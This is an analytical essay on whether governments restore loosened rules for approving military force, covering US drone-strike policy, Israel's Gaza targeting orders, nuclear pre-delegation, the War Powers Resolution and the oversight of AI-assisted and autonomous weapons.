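Governments have tightened their rules on approving force quickly, in one case within a month, but have often loosened them again or found ways round them. These rules should be easier to restore than those on gas, submarines and bombing, because each needs the consent of only one government, while dozens had to agree before treaties restored the others.

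### Do emergency powers recede?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government works like a ratchet, growing in emergencies and afterwards shrinking only part of the way back. His main cases were the two world wars and the Depression. The federal government ended many emergency agencies and controls when each crisis passed, but it kept more power than it would have had without the crisis. Some laws stayed on the books and were used again, as when Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks in March 1933 under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act. Higgs also thought that people got used to measures they had once resisted.

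The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reply in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that emergency powers have often receded. Abraham Lincoln's government held civilians without trial during the Civil War, Woodrow Wilson's jailed critics of the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt's interned Japanese Americans. None of these policies became normal in peacetime. Posner and Vermeule also question why a later government could not reverse an expansion of emergency powers. If voters and judges know that such powers tend to last, they can resist them harder at the start.

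The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Higgs wrote mostly about economic controls and counted an incomplete retreat as a ratchet, while Posner and Vermeule wrote mostly about civil liberties and counted a large retreat as evidence against one. A fair test therefore has to establish whether a rule came back towards its earlier level and measure how far.

### American strikes outside war zones

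By the early 2010s the United States was killing terrorism suspects in countries where it was not fighting a conventional war, and approval for strikes was already slow. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011–12. Commanders needed the agreement of seven decision-makers, including the President, and any one of them could stop an operation.

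President Barack Obama made the process a standing rule in May 2013. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), an agency such as the Defense Department first wrote an operational plan, which lawyers and senior officials reviewed before the President decided on it. The agency then needed approval for each named person it wanted to kill. Its head could approve a target only if the heads of the other national-security departments all agreed and the President knew about it. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American, the President decided.

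The 2013 rules applied only outside "areas of active hostilities". Early in 2017 President Donald Trump declared parts of Yemen and Somalia to be such areas, which exempted them from the rules without changing the text. Later that year he replaced the rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). President Joe Biden tightened the rules again in October 2022 with the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*.

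| | 2013, Obama | 2017, Trump | 2022, Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan | The President | The President in listed cases, such as a group not yet approved; otherwise the departments' deputy heads | The President, country by country |
| Who approves a named target | The agency head if all the principals agree; otherwise the President | Whoever the plan designates | The President |
| Who may be a target | Someone who poses a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | A target belonging to a group that is fighting the United States or poses such a threat | A member of an approved group who personally poses such a threat |
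| Risk to non-combatants | "Near certainty" that none will die or suffer injury, except in extraordinary circumstances | The same near certainty, but plans may include variations | The same near certainty, unless the President approves a variance |
| First written report | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign | Within 48 hours, after a notification at the time |

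The standard for protecting civilians hardly changed between the three texts, but the level at which strikes were approved changed a great deal. In 2017 an agency could ask for approval of "a persistent campaign" and propose in the same document how far down the chain the power to approve strikes should go. Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed* reported that this pre-delegation let commanders in the field attack without asking Washington each time. A near-certainty test is probably also weaker when the officer who wants the strike applies it.

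Few people outside government could follow these changes as they happened. The Obama administration published a summary in 2013 but released the full rules only in August 2016, when a lawsuit threatened to force their release. The Trump administration refused to confirm or deny that its rules existed until a court ordered it to end the secrecy, according to the ACLU (2020), the civil-liberties group that had sued alongside *The New York Times*. The text was released in 2021, after Biden had suspended the rules on his first day in office, as ABC17 News reported.

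Suspending the rules took one day, but replacing them took about 21 months. Even then, the new memorandum revoked the 2017 rules only as each country plan came into force. It also did not cover strikes in self-defence, including the defence of foreign partners, which is a large exception where American troops work beside a local army. In August 2021, while the review was under way, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Commanders had launched it as a self-defence strike in a country that still counted as a war zone, so the White House process for other countries would not have stopped it.

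Biden's rules lasted 27 months. Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his own text from 2017, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). He could do this ten days into his term because the old rules were ready. In February his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive in Germany that gave commanders in Africa more freedom to choose targets. An official told the Air Force Times that senior officers could now strike members of designated terrorist groups without White House approval (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025). Officers had complained that the earlier process was too slow for moving targets.

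American strikes in Somalia then rose sharply. *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (Long War Journal, 2026) counts 48 under Biden and at least 207 in Trump's second term by July 2026. The approval rules don't explain all of this increase. *The Escalation of U.S. Airstrikes in Somalia* (2025) notes that the militant group al-Shabaab was on the offensive and that a regional government was fighting Islamic State in the north. At least seven of the first 38 strikes were officially in defence of partner forces, a category that had needed no White House approval under Biden either. But the targets also changed. Both operations that the Biden administration announced against Islamic State in Somalia targeted senior leaders, whereas the 2025 strikes appear to have extended to lower-ranking members.

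It is hard to tell whether the looser rules have killed more civilians, because Africa Command stopped publishing its estimates of deaths in spring 2025. The government has also dismantled some of what a future president would need to tighten the rules again. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes how Hegseth removed the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. He told reporters that he did not want "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". A new president could restore the 2022 memorandum quickly, but rebuilding a staff of experienced analysts would take much longer.

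### Israel's orders of October 2023

The Israeli military lowered the rank needed to approve a strike and, at the same time, raised the number of civilians an officer could put at risk. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is the fullest account, a *New York Times* investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Most of them spoke anonymously, but the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October and said that its forces had kept to the law.

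Israeli protocols set four levels of risk to civilians. At level zero, officers could put no civilians in danger, and at the next three levels they could risk up to five, ten or twenty civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians, but rarely to ten or more.

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, the Israeli high command made the top level standard. Mid-ranking officers could now risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking militants, including men at home with their families. They needed a senior commander's permission only for strikes near sensitive sites such as schools and clinics. Warning shots on roofs, which had given families time to leave, became optional and then rare.

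The next evening the high command allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Officials described the figure as a cap, but a scholar the newspaper consulted thought officers might treat it as a quota. The high command dropped the cap two days later without replacing it. To target a few Hamas leaders, senior generals or politicians approved strikes that they knew would endanger more than 100 people. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) includes later accounts by Israeli veterans, one of whom spoke of authorising the potential killing of 300 people.

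The high command first tightened the rules after 29 days, on 5 November, when it required special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January 2024 officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes above that number, except those against the most senior Hamas commanders. Foreign governments were protesting by then, and the air force was running short of guidance kits for its bombs, so restraint also saved ammunition. But a mid-ranking officer could still approve most strikes that endangered ten people or fewer. That limit was half the earlier 20 but still well above the pre-war norm.

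These limits depended on estimates of how many people were in a building, which were often wrong. Officers commonly based them on mobile-phone use across the surrounding neighbourhood, assuming that the building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. On 16 November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel hit a house in a largely emptied part of Gaza City. The newspaper calculated that this method would have put only a handful of people inside. Two survivors said that 52 relatives had gathered there and that at least 42 died. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 would not have saved them, because the expected toll would already have been well below 10.

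Later in the war, amid unease in the military about civilian deaths, the air force chief began to approve every air attack himself, according to Ynet's *Gaza war exposes rifts within IDF over civilian casualties*. Defence sources quoted in Ynet's *IDF*, a report on the approval process, said that reviewers had rejected hundreds of targets because the expected harm was disproportionate. If so, the process restrained some attacks. But the same report quotes an official who said that the rules of engagement had not changed. No public evidence shows that the high command returned to the earlier limits on civilian deaths.

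The rank required for approval rose above its wartime level only after the ceasefire of October 2025. In August 2026, all strikes in Gaza began to require approval from the chief of staff, Israel's highest officer, where a division commander's approval had previously been enough, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Gaza strikes to require chief of staff's approval amid policy changes*. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that targeted killings also needed the political leadership's consent. Officers told Ben Kimon (2026), in *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*, that troops could still act against immediate threats.

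Some evidence suggests that commanders obeyed. Ynet's *New Gaza restrictions* describes a strike on a Hamas commander that the chief of staff approved under the new rule. Before the change, the military could have carried out several such strikes in a day. But the order followed American pressure and a mediator's request for a two-week halt while Hamas negotiated. It may have been more a bargaining measure than a lasting correction, and officers have not yet had to follow it in a new war.

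### Nuclear weapons from Eisenhower to the coded lock

At first, only the President could authorize the use of nuclear weapons in the United States' arsenal, a rule that Harry Truman's government made formal policy in 1948. Truman also left the bombs with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, so the armed forces would have had to ask for them. Dwight Eisenhower moved most of the growing stockpile into military hands during the 1950s. His advisers feared that a surprise Soviet attack would kill the President or cut his communications before he could order a reply.

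Eisenhower answered this with pre-delegation. In 1956 he approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defence without a fresh order, and in May 1957 he signed a wider authorisation. Senior commanders received their detailed instructions in December 1959. If there was no time to reach the President or anyone entitled to act for him, they could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States or their own forces against a major attack, or to retaliate for a nuclear one. Eisenhower worried about commanders acting rashly, and he was nervous about putting the policy on paper.

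The authority may also have spread further than he intended. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the commander there had passed this authority to his own subordinates. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned the new President, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

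Kennedy distrusted the instructions but did not cancel them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he insisted on a new order to the Americans who controlled nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy. They were not to fire without his specific approval, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. A Pentagon official objected that standing orders already covered this, but Kennedy wanted the new order sent anyway.

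Lyndon Johnson renewed the authority in 1964. That autumn his election opponent, Barry Goldwater, argued for giving some commanders more freedom to use small nuclear weapons, and Johnson assured voters that only the President could release them. Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968. The earlier instructions had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing after an attack, even a conventional one. His advisers persuaded him to separate the responses against the two countries and to rule out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. This partial withdrawal came 11 years after Eisenhower's authorisation. Some historians think a form of pre-delegation survived into the 1980s.

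The coded lock addressed a different danger, that someone would use a weapon without authority. In 1960 members of Congress who toured NATO bases found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs attached and little more than a sentry to prevent a pilot from taking off. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory had a device that would keep a warhead from arming until someone entered a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons deployed with NATO forces in Europe. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

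Commanders worried that a lock might fail in a crisis or that the code might not arrive, and the locks spread slowly. The bomber force received them mostly in the 1970s. Submarine crews could launch without a code from outside until the late 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. If he was right, the officers responsible for the rule had left the locks in place but made them ineffective. The Air Force denies his account.

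The lock and the policy only worked together. A lock stops a pilot or a terrorist who has no code, but not a commander who has the code and a standing authorisation to use it. Johnson's 1968 decision narrowed what such a commander was authorised to do. It is unknown whether commanders would have obeyed the narrower rule under attack, since none faced that choice.

### Congress and the War Powers Resolution

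The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents had weakened that power long before the Vietnam War. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a vote in Congress. In August 1964, after two reported attacks on US ships, one of which did not happen, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave Johnson almost unlimited authority to use force in South-East Asia. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, but Nixon kept fighting on his own authority as commander-in-chief, and in 1973 the public learned that he had secretly bombed Cambodia.

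In November 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. It requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours. If Congress has not approved the operation after 60 days, he must end it, although he may take another 30 to withdraw the troops safely. Congress could also order an earlier withdrawal by a vote of both houses, which the President could not veto.

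Congress effectively lost the last of these powers in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in an immigration case. It now has to pass an ordinary law and needs two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Congress voted in 2019 to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen and in 2020 to restrain Trump from fighting Iran. Trump vetoed both measures, and Congress failed to override him.

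Presidents have weakened the 60-day limit mainly by interpretation. The 60 days start when the President has to report under one paragraph of the law. Presidents have sent well over 100 reports, but only Gerald Ford's 1975 report on the rescue of the *Mayaguez* crew cited that paragraph, and the fighting was over by the time he sent it. In the others, presidents have generally said they were reporting "consistent with" the law. In 1999 Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, although a motion to authorise the air war failed in the House of Representatives on a 213–213 tie about five weeks into the campaign. His lawyers argued that Congress had approved the war by funding it. In 2011 Obama's lawyers argued that American air operations over Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces were in little danger.

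The Trump administration took that argument further in its attacks on boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. It told Congress in late 2025 that the limit did not apply, because the crews could not endanger the American forces firing at them. On this reading, the less the other side can fight back, the less a president needs Congress's approval. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes. The strikes had killed at least 240 people by November 2026 (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*). The White House report for 2025 cites the President's own constitutional authority as the basis for the strikes, as it does for those on Iran's nuclear sites and on the Houthis in Yemen.

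The Resolution has been of some use. In 1983 Congress used it to set an 18-month limit on the deployment of marines in Lebanon. Presidents also obtained votes before the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, although they denied needing them. Several operations ended within its 60-day limit, but their planners may have wanted quick victories anyway. Congress has had more success by cutting off money, as it did in 1973 to stop the bombing of Cambodia and in 1993 to set a date for leaving Somalia.

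Authorisations of force have been hard to end. Congress repealed its 2002 authorisation for war with Iraq only in December 2025, and the repeal changed little, because American forces in Iraq and Syria continued to operate under a 2001 authorisation. Congress passed that law three days after the attacks of 11 September, authorising force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. On 25 December 2025 the United States cited it as authority for strikes on Islamic State in Nigeria, a group that did not exist under that name in 2001.

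### Ratchet or pendulum?

The War Powers case fits Higgs's account best. Congress restored its role in the text of the law, but presidents kept most of the freedom they had gained between 1950 and 1973, and each new reading of "hostilities" became a precedent for the next. The 2001 authorisation is an even clearer example of an emergency law that outlived its emergency. Both outcomes are largely consistent with *The Executive Unbound* (2010), in which Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains modern presidents more than statutes do. But that argument weakens their reply to Higgs here, because it means that whether a power is given up depends on whether anyone in politics wants that to happen.

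The nuclear case gives Posner and Vermeule more support, because presidents narrowed the authority and added locks during the Cold War, before the danger had passed. But Eisenhower's arrangement was never fully undone. Truman's civilian custody of finished weapons did not return, and nobody in Washington seriously proposes restoring it now.

American strike rules have changed with the presidency. A new president loosened them in 2017, another suspended the looser rules in 2021, and the first restored his own version in 2025. No new attack on the scale of 2001 explains these changes. The rules seem to move back and forth rather than loosen permanently. Yet all three texts, including the strict ones, are based on the assumption that the United States may kill suspects in countries where it is not at war. Since 2013 the argument has been about who must approve a strike. Higgs would see that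 as a change in what people consider normal.

Israel's orders are the hardest to judge. The tightening that began in November 2023 left the civilian limit well above its original level, as the ratchet thesis predicts. The approval rule of August 2026 requires a higher rank than the wartime rule did, but it is a ceasefire rule. If there were a ratchet, officers would treat 20 civilians as an established starting point instead of an exception in the opening orders of the next war.

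These four cases come from only two countries, both with unusually persistent journalists and litigants. Governments elsewhere have presumably loosened and tightened such rules without outsiders finding out, so the pattern could be quite different.

### Rules that one government controls

Presidents can change force-approval rules without the agreement of other governments, which restoring a treaty requires. Biden could suspend the 2017 rules in a day, whereas the gas ban took nearly seven years. But a treaty also gives other governments a reason to object when someone breaks it. Force-approval rules don't, so no foreign government had any right to complain when Trump brought the 2017 rules back.

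Reciprocity does little to support these rules either. In Morrow's account, warring parties hold to a treaty because each can respond in kind if the other breaches it. An enemy can't easily respond in kind to a change in which officer approves a strike, and often doesn't know about it. The pressure to tighten the rules has instead come from an election in the United States and, in Israel, from foreign protests and then from Washington. Such pressure can work fast, but it fades when the government changes or an ally loses interest.

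Secrecy makes the difference larger. Soldiers notice a gas attack at once, but Israel's order of 7 October stayed secret for more than 14 months, the 2017 rules for over three years, and Eisenhower's authorisation until the 1990s. People cannot campaign to restore a limit if they do not know it has been lifted. Secrecy can also hide a tightening, as it did in 1968, so that the government gets no credit for restraint and faces no consequences for abandoning it later.

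How long a rule lasts seems to depend partly on how hard it is to undo. A president can cancel a memorandum with a signature, but a statute is harder to repeal, so presidents have left the War Powers Resolution in place and argued about its wording. Removing coded locks would mean altering a large number of warheads, and the engineers who maintain them would know. Handing out the codes in advance would be much easier, and nobody outside the chain of command would see it.

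## Which rules require human approval of force today?

Human approval of force can mean that an officer approves a single strike or that senior officials approve a weapon that later picks its own targets. The main American policy on autonomous weapons deals mostly with approving weapons. The rules of engagement govern approval of single strikes, and commanders can change these rules and often keep them secret. In a war fought with artificial intelligence, commanders could therefore remove much of the human approval of strikes without breaking the policy that people usually cite as guaranteeing it.

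### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the word "appropriate" as unclear as it was in 2012. The vagueness is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". Its meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The briefing adds that human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, not that they control it manually.

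How much human approval a weapon needs depends on how the Pentagon classifies it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as many homing missiles, attacks only the targets or the "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage.

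Suppose a commander sends twenty armed drones over a stretch of sea for two hours, with orders to attack any missile boat of a certain class. Nobody will look at a boat before a drone hits it. Because the order names a class of boat rather than a particular flotilla, the drones count as autonomous, and senior officials must normally have approved them for this kind of use. If they have, the operation can comply with the directive, because the commander used human judgment in choosing the area, hours and class of boat, and in deciding that the attack was lawful. The directive does not require another human decision each time the drones find a boat.

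The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before forces receive it, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check the testing, the legal review and the operators' training. They also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request new instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review.

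Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt. That exemption is sensible, since nobody can make a separate decision about each missile in a salvo, and it does not cover weapons that select people as targets. Jammers and other non-lethal devices used against equipment are exempt too.

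The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver leaves the rules on testing and human judgment in force, but it removes the main point at which senior officials check whether a new weapon meets them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the review has worked. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet had to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's refusal to comment on reviews of particular weapons.

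Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. Earlier laws require it to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and to report yearly until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements do not let Congress block a waiver or a change to the directive.

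The directive covers weapons but not every program that helps to choose targets, and this gap matters more as AI improves. If software proposes a building and an officer orders an ordinary bomber to attack it, the officer's approval depends on the rules of engagement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system.

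### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year.

The order requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as having the ability to be monitored and subjected to corrective action. A supervised autonomous weapon would meet that definition without anyone approving its attacks in advance. The order also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to keep "rigorous oversight", but it does not use the phrase "human judgment".

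A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. One practical reason for yearly reviews is that the technology changes quickly. The reviews also give officials a regular chance to loosen the rule, though a later government could use them to tighten it.

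The June order had a more immediate effect on the rules for nuclear weapons. It rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The order therefore appears to have removed one of the clearest human-approval rules in American policy.

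This does not put AI in charge of a nuclear launch. The Pentagon also committed to human control of launches in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and in November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But these are statements of policy that a later leader can abandon. Trump told *Time* magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America reported. That assurance goes further than Directive 3000.09, but it is not an order, and a later leader can abandon it too.

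Some limits on military AI were in suppliers' contracts. In January Hegseth told his department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that Hegseth then ordered officials to designate it a supply-chain risk.

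Under the June order, no company may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. There is a good argument for this, since voters do not choose a supplier's managers, and a system that stopped working in battle could get soldiers killed. But "any lawful use" leaves the question of human approval to the law and Pentagon policy, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision for every strike.

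### The Senate's version and a new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill five days after Trump signed the order. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains, the text came largely from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would write the directive's human-judgment standard and senior review into law. It would also require:

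- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic used to select targets
- a central collection of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

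The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and the bill's requirements for supervision and intervention would still allow a weapon to attack before anyone had approved the particular target. The bill's main advantage over the directive is that a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work while the administration was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

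The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, left more to the Pentagon but covered some targeting work that the Senate's weapon rules might miss. It would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the analyst Bryan Clark, who thought this would be a "big change". In the summer, Liang said it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate provisions. They will bind nobody unless both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

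The Pentagon is creating an organisation to use such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command. If it does not pass legislation, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

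The command's approved mission is to build up cheap unmanned forces quickly and "deliver persistent combat power". This does not conflict with human approval, but if Legro is right that armed services resist restraints that interfere with how they want to fight, a command whose success depends on large numbers of drones may come to see approval as a delay. Funding is also growing faster than the rules. The administration asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, up from $225 million, and Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Joni Ernst thought the country "probably" lagged on policy.

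### What other governments accept

The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set in advance. The commander with the twenty drones could meet the British standard too, if the limits on area, time and target were tight enough for the setting.

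China has said it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers for the UN talks, Chinese diplomats described an unacceptable weapon as one that acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon with an ordinary off switch would probably fall outside that definition. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide what form human control takes. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported.

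The main UN talks on the subject take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has worked on it since 2017. The group's first session of 2026 ended in Geneva on 6 March with governments still sharply divided over the draft text, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The group's task was to prepare recommendations for the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026.

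The talks work by consensus, so any one government can block a binding rule. About 30 countries have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States does not support one, and argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian harm. It has instead promoted a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

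### How human approval disappears

Repeal is the easiest kind of removal to recognise. The June order, for example, cancelled Biden's guidance on nuclear decisions. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal warns that the executive can also reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a Pentagon directive without Congress's approval. The duty to notify congressional committees makes a secret revision harder, but the public may still hear about it late.

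Under the 2023 directive, the Deputy Secretary could waive senior review for an urgently needed weapon without changing the directive's text, so officials could still accurately describe the review as policy. If every new weapon in a long war is urgent, waivers could become routine.

Delegating the approval of force keeps the decision with a human but moves it to a lower rank. In October 2023, Israel gave mid-ranking officers authority that had belonged to their seniors. Junior officers may know the local situation better than a general, but they usually have less time and less standing to refuse, and they see less of the total harm from many separate approvals.

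When a commander approves a whole class of targets, the human decision comes earlier. In the example of the missile boats, the commander decided before launch, when the sea was empty of other traffic. An hour later, a fishing fleet may be sailing among the missile boats. Unless the drones or an operator can detect the change and stop the attack, it will proceed on outdated information. This is also a legal problem, because Article 57 of Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm becomes excessive.

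Approval can also become too quick to be meaningful. Suppose ten officers each work one 12-hour shift a day, for a total of 7,200 minutes. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have 7.2 minutes for each target, without breaks. At 5,000 targets, they have just over 1.4 minutes. Keeping 7.2 minutes per target would then require fifty officers, or a hundred if two officers had to check every target separately.

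When officers have less time to review each proposal, many more mistakes can get through. Suppose one proposal in twenty is wrong. Among 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong, and if the officers catch 80 per cent of them, 10 get through. Among 5,000 proposals, 250 are wrong, and if the hurried officers catch only 40 per cent, 150 get through, which is fifteen times as many. These error rates are invented, but some drop in accuracy is likely when people have a fifth of the time.

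The average review time does not show whether a particular review was real. Analysts may have spent days on a target before it reached the officer, who then needs only to check that nothing has changed. Officers can also review easy cases quickly to leave more time for difficult ones. A short review is most worrying when the same software found the target, assembled the evidence and estimated the civilian harm, because the officer then has nothing independent to check the software's output against.

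### AI-assisted targeting in current wars

American forces were using AI to help find targets well before 2026. After strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, an official at US Central Command said that computer vision had helped identify targets for more than 85 of them, and that people had checked the results. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes the Army's 18th Airborne Corps' goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. In exercises, about 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven software did work comparable to that of a cell of about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, they would have 1.2 minutes for each one. That figure combines a goal with the staffing in an exercise, so it does not measure how long officers took to approve strikes in combat.

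The most specific evidence of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, the ten officers in the example could approve 21,600 targets a day. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The testimony is detailed but anonymous, and it does not show how long most officers took.

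In Ukraine, the best-documented use of AI in attacks is guiding drones through the last part of their flight. An operator chooses a target on video, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the connection. Because a human selects the target, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. Claims of greater autonomy are harder to check. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out some attacks without an operator. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets itself. The first claim came from a manufacturer and the second from an enemy, and a drone's ability to choose targets does not show how often troops let it do so.

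American strikes in the war with Iran were under way by 28 February 2026. That September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their reasoning that AI plays a growing part in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene. The shorter time makes their concern plausible, but they inferred how speed affects judgment and did not measure how officers reviewed targets in Iran.

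A deadly strike on a school at Minab added to the concern about AI targeting. Old intelligence or a misread photograph could lead to such a strike without AI, so the deaths alone are not evidence that software proposed the school or that an officer approved the attack too quickly. Investigators would need to know where the target came from, what evidence the officer saw and how long the review lasted. The target-selection records in the Senate committee's draft would help with some of this, but only for the systems the law covered.

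## Could approval rules dropped in an AI-era war be restored?

No government has yet dropped human approval of strikes in a war run largely with AI and had to decide afterward whether to restore it. Any answer therefore relies on older cases and guesses about how AI will change armies.

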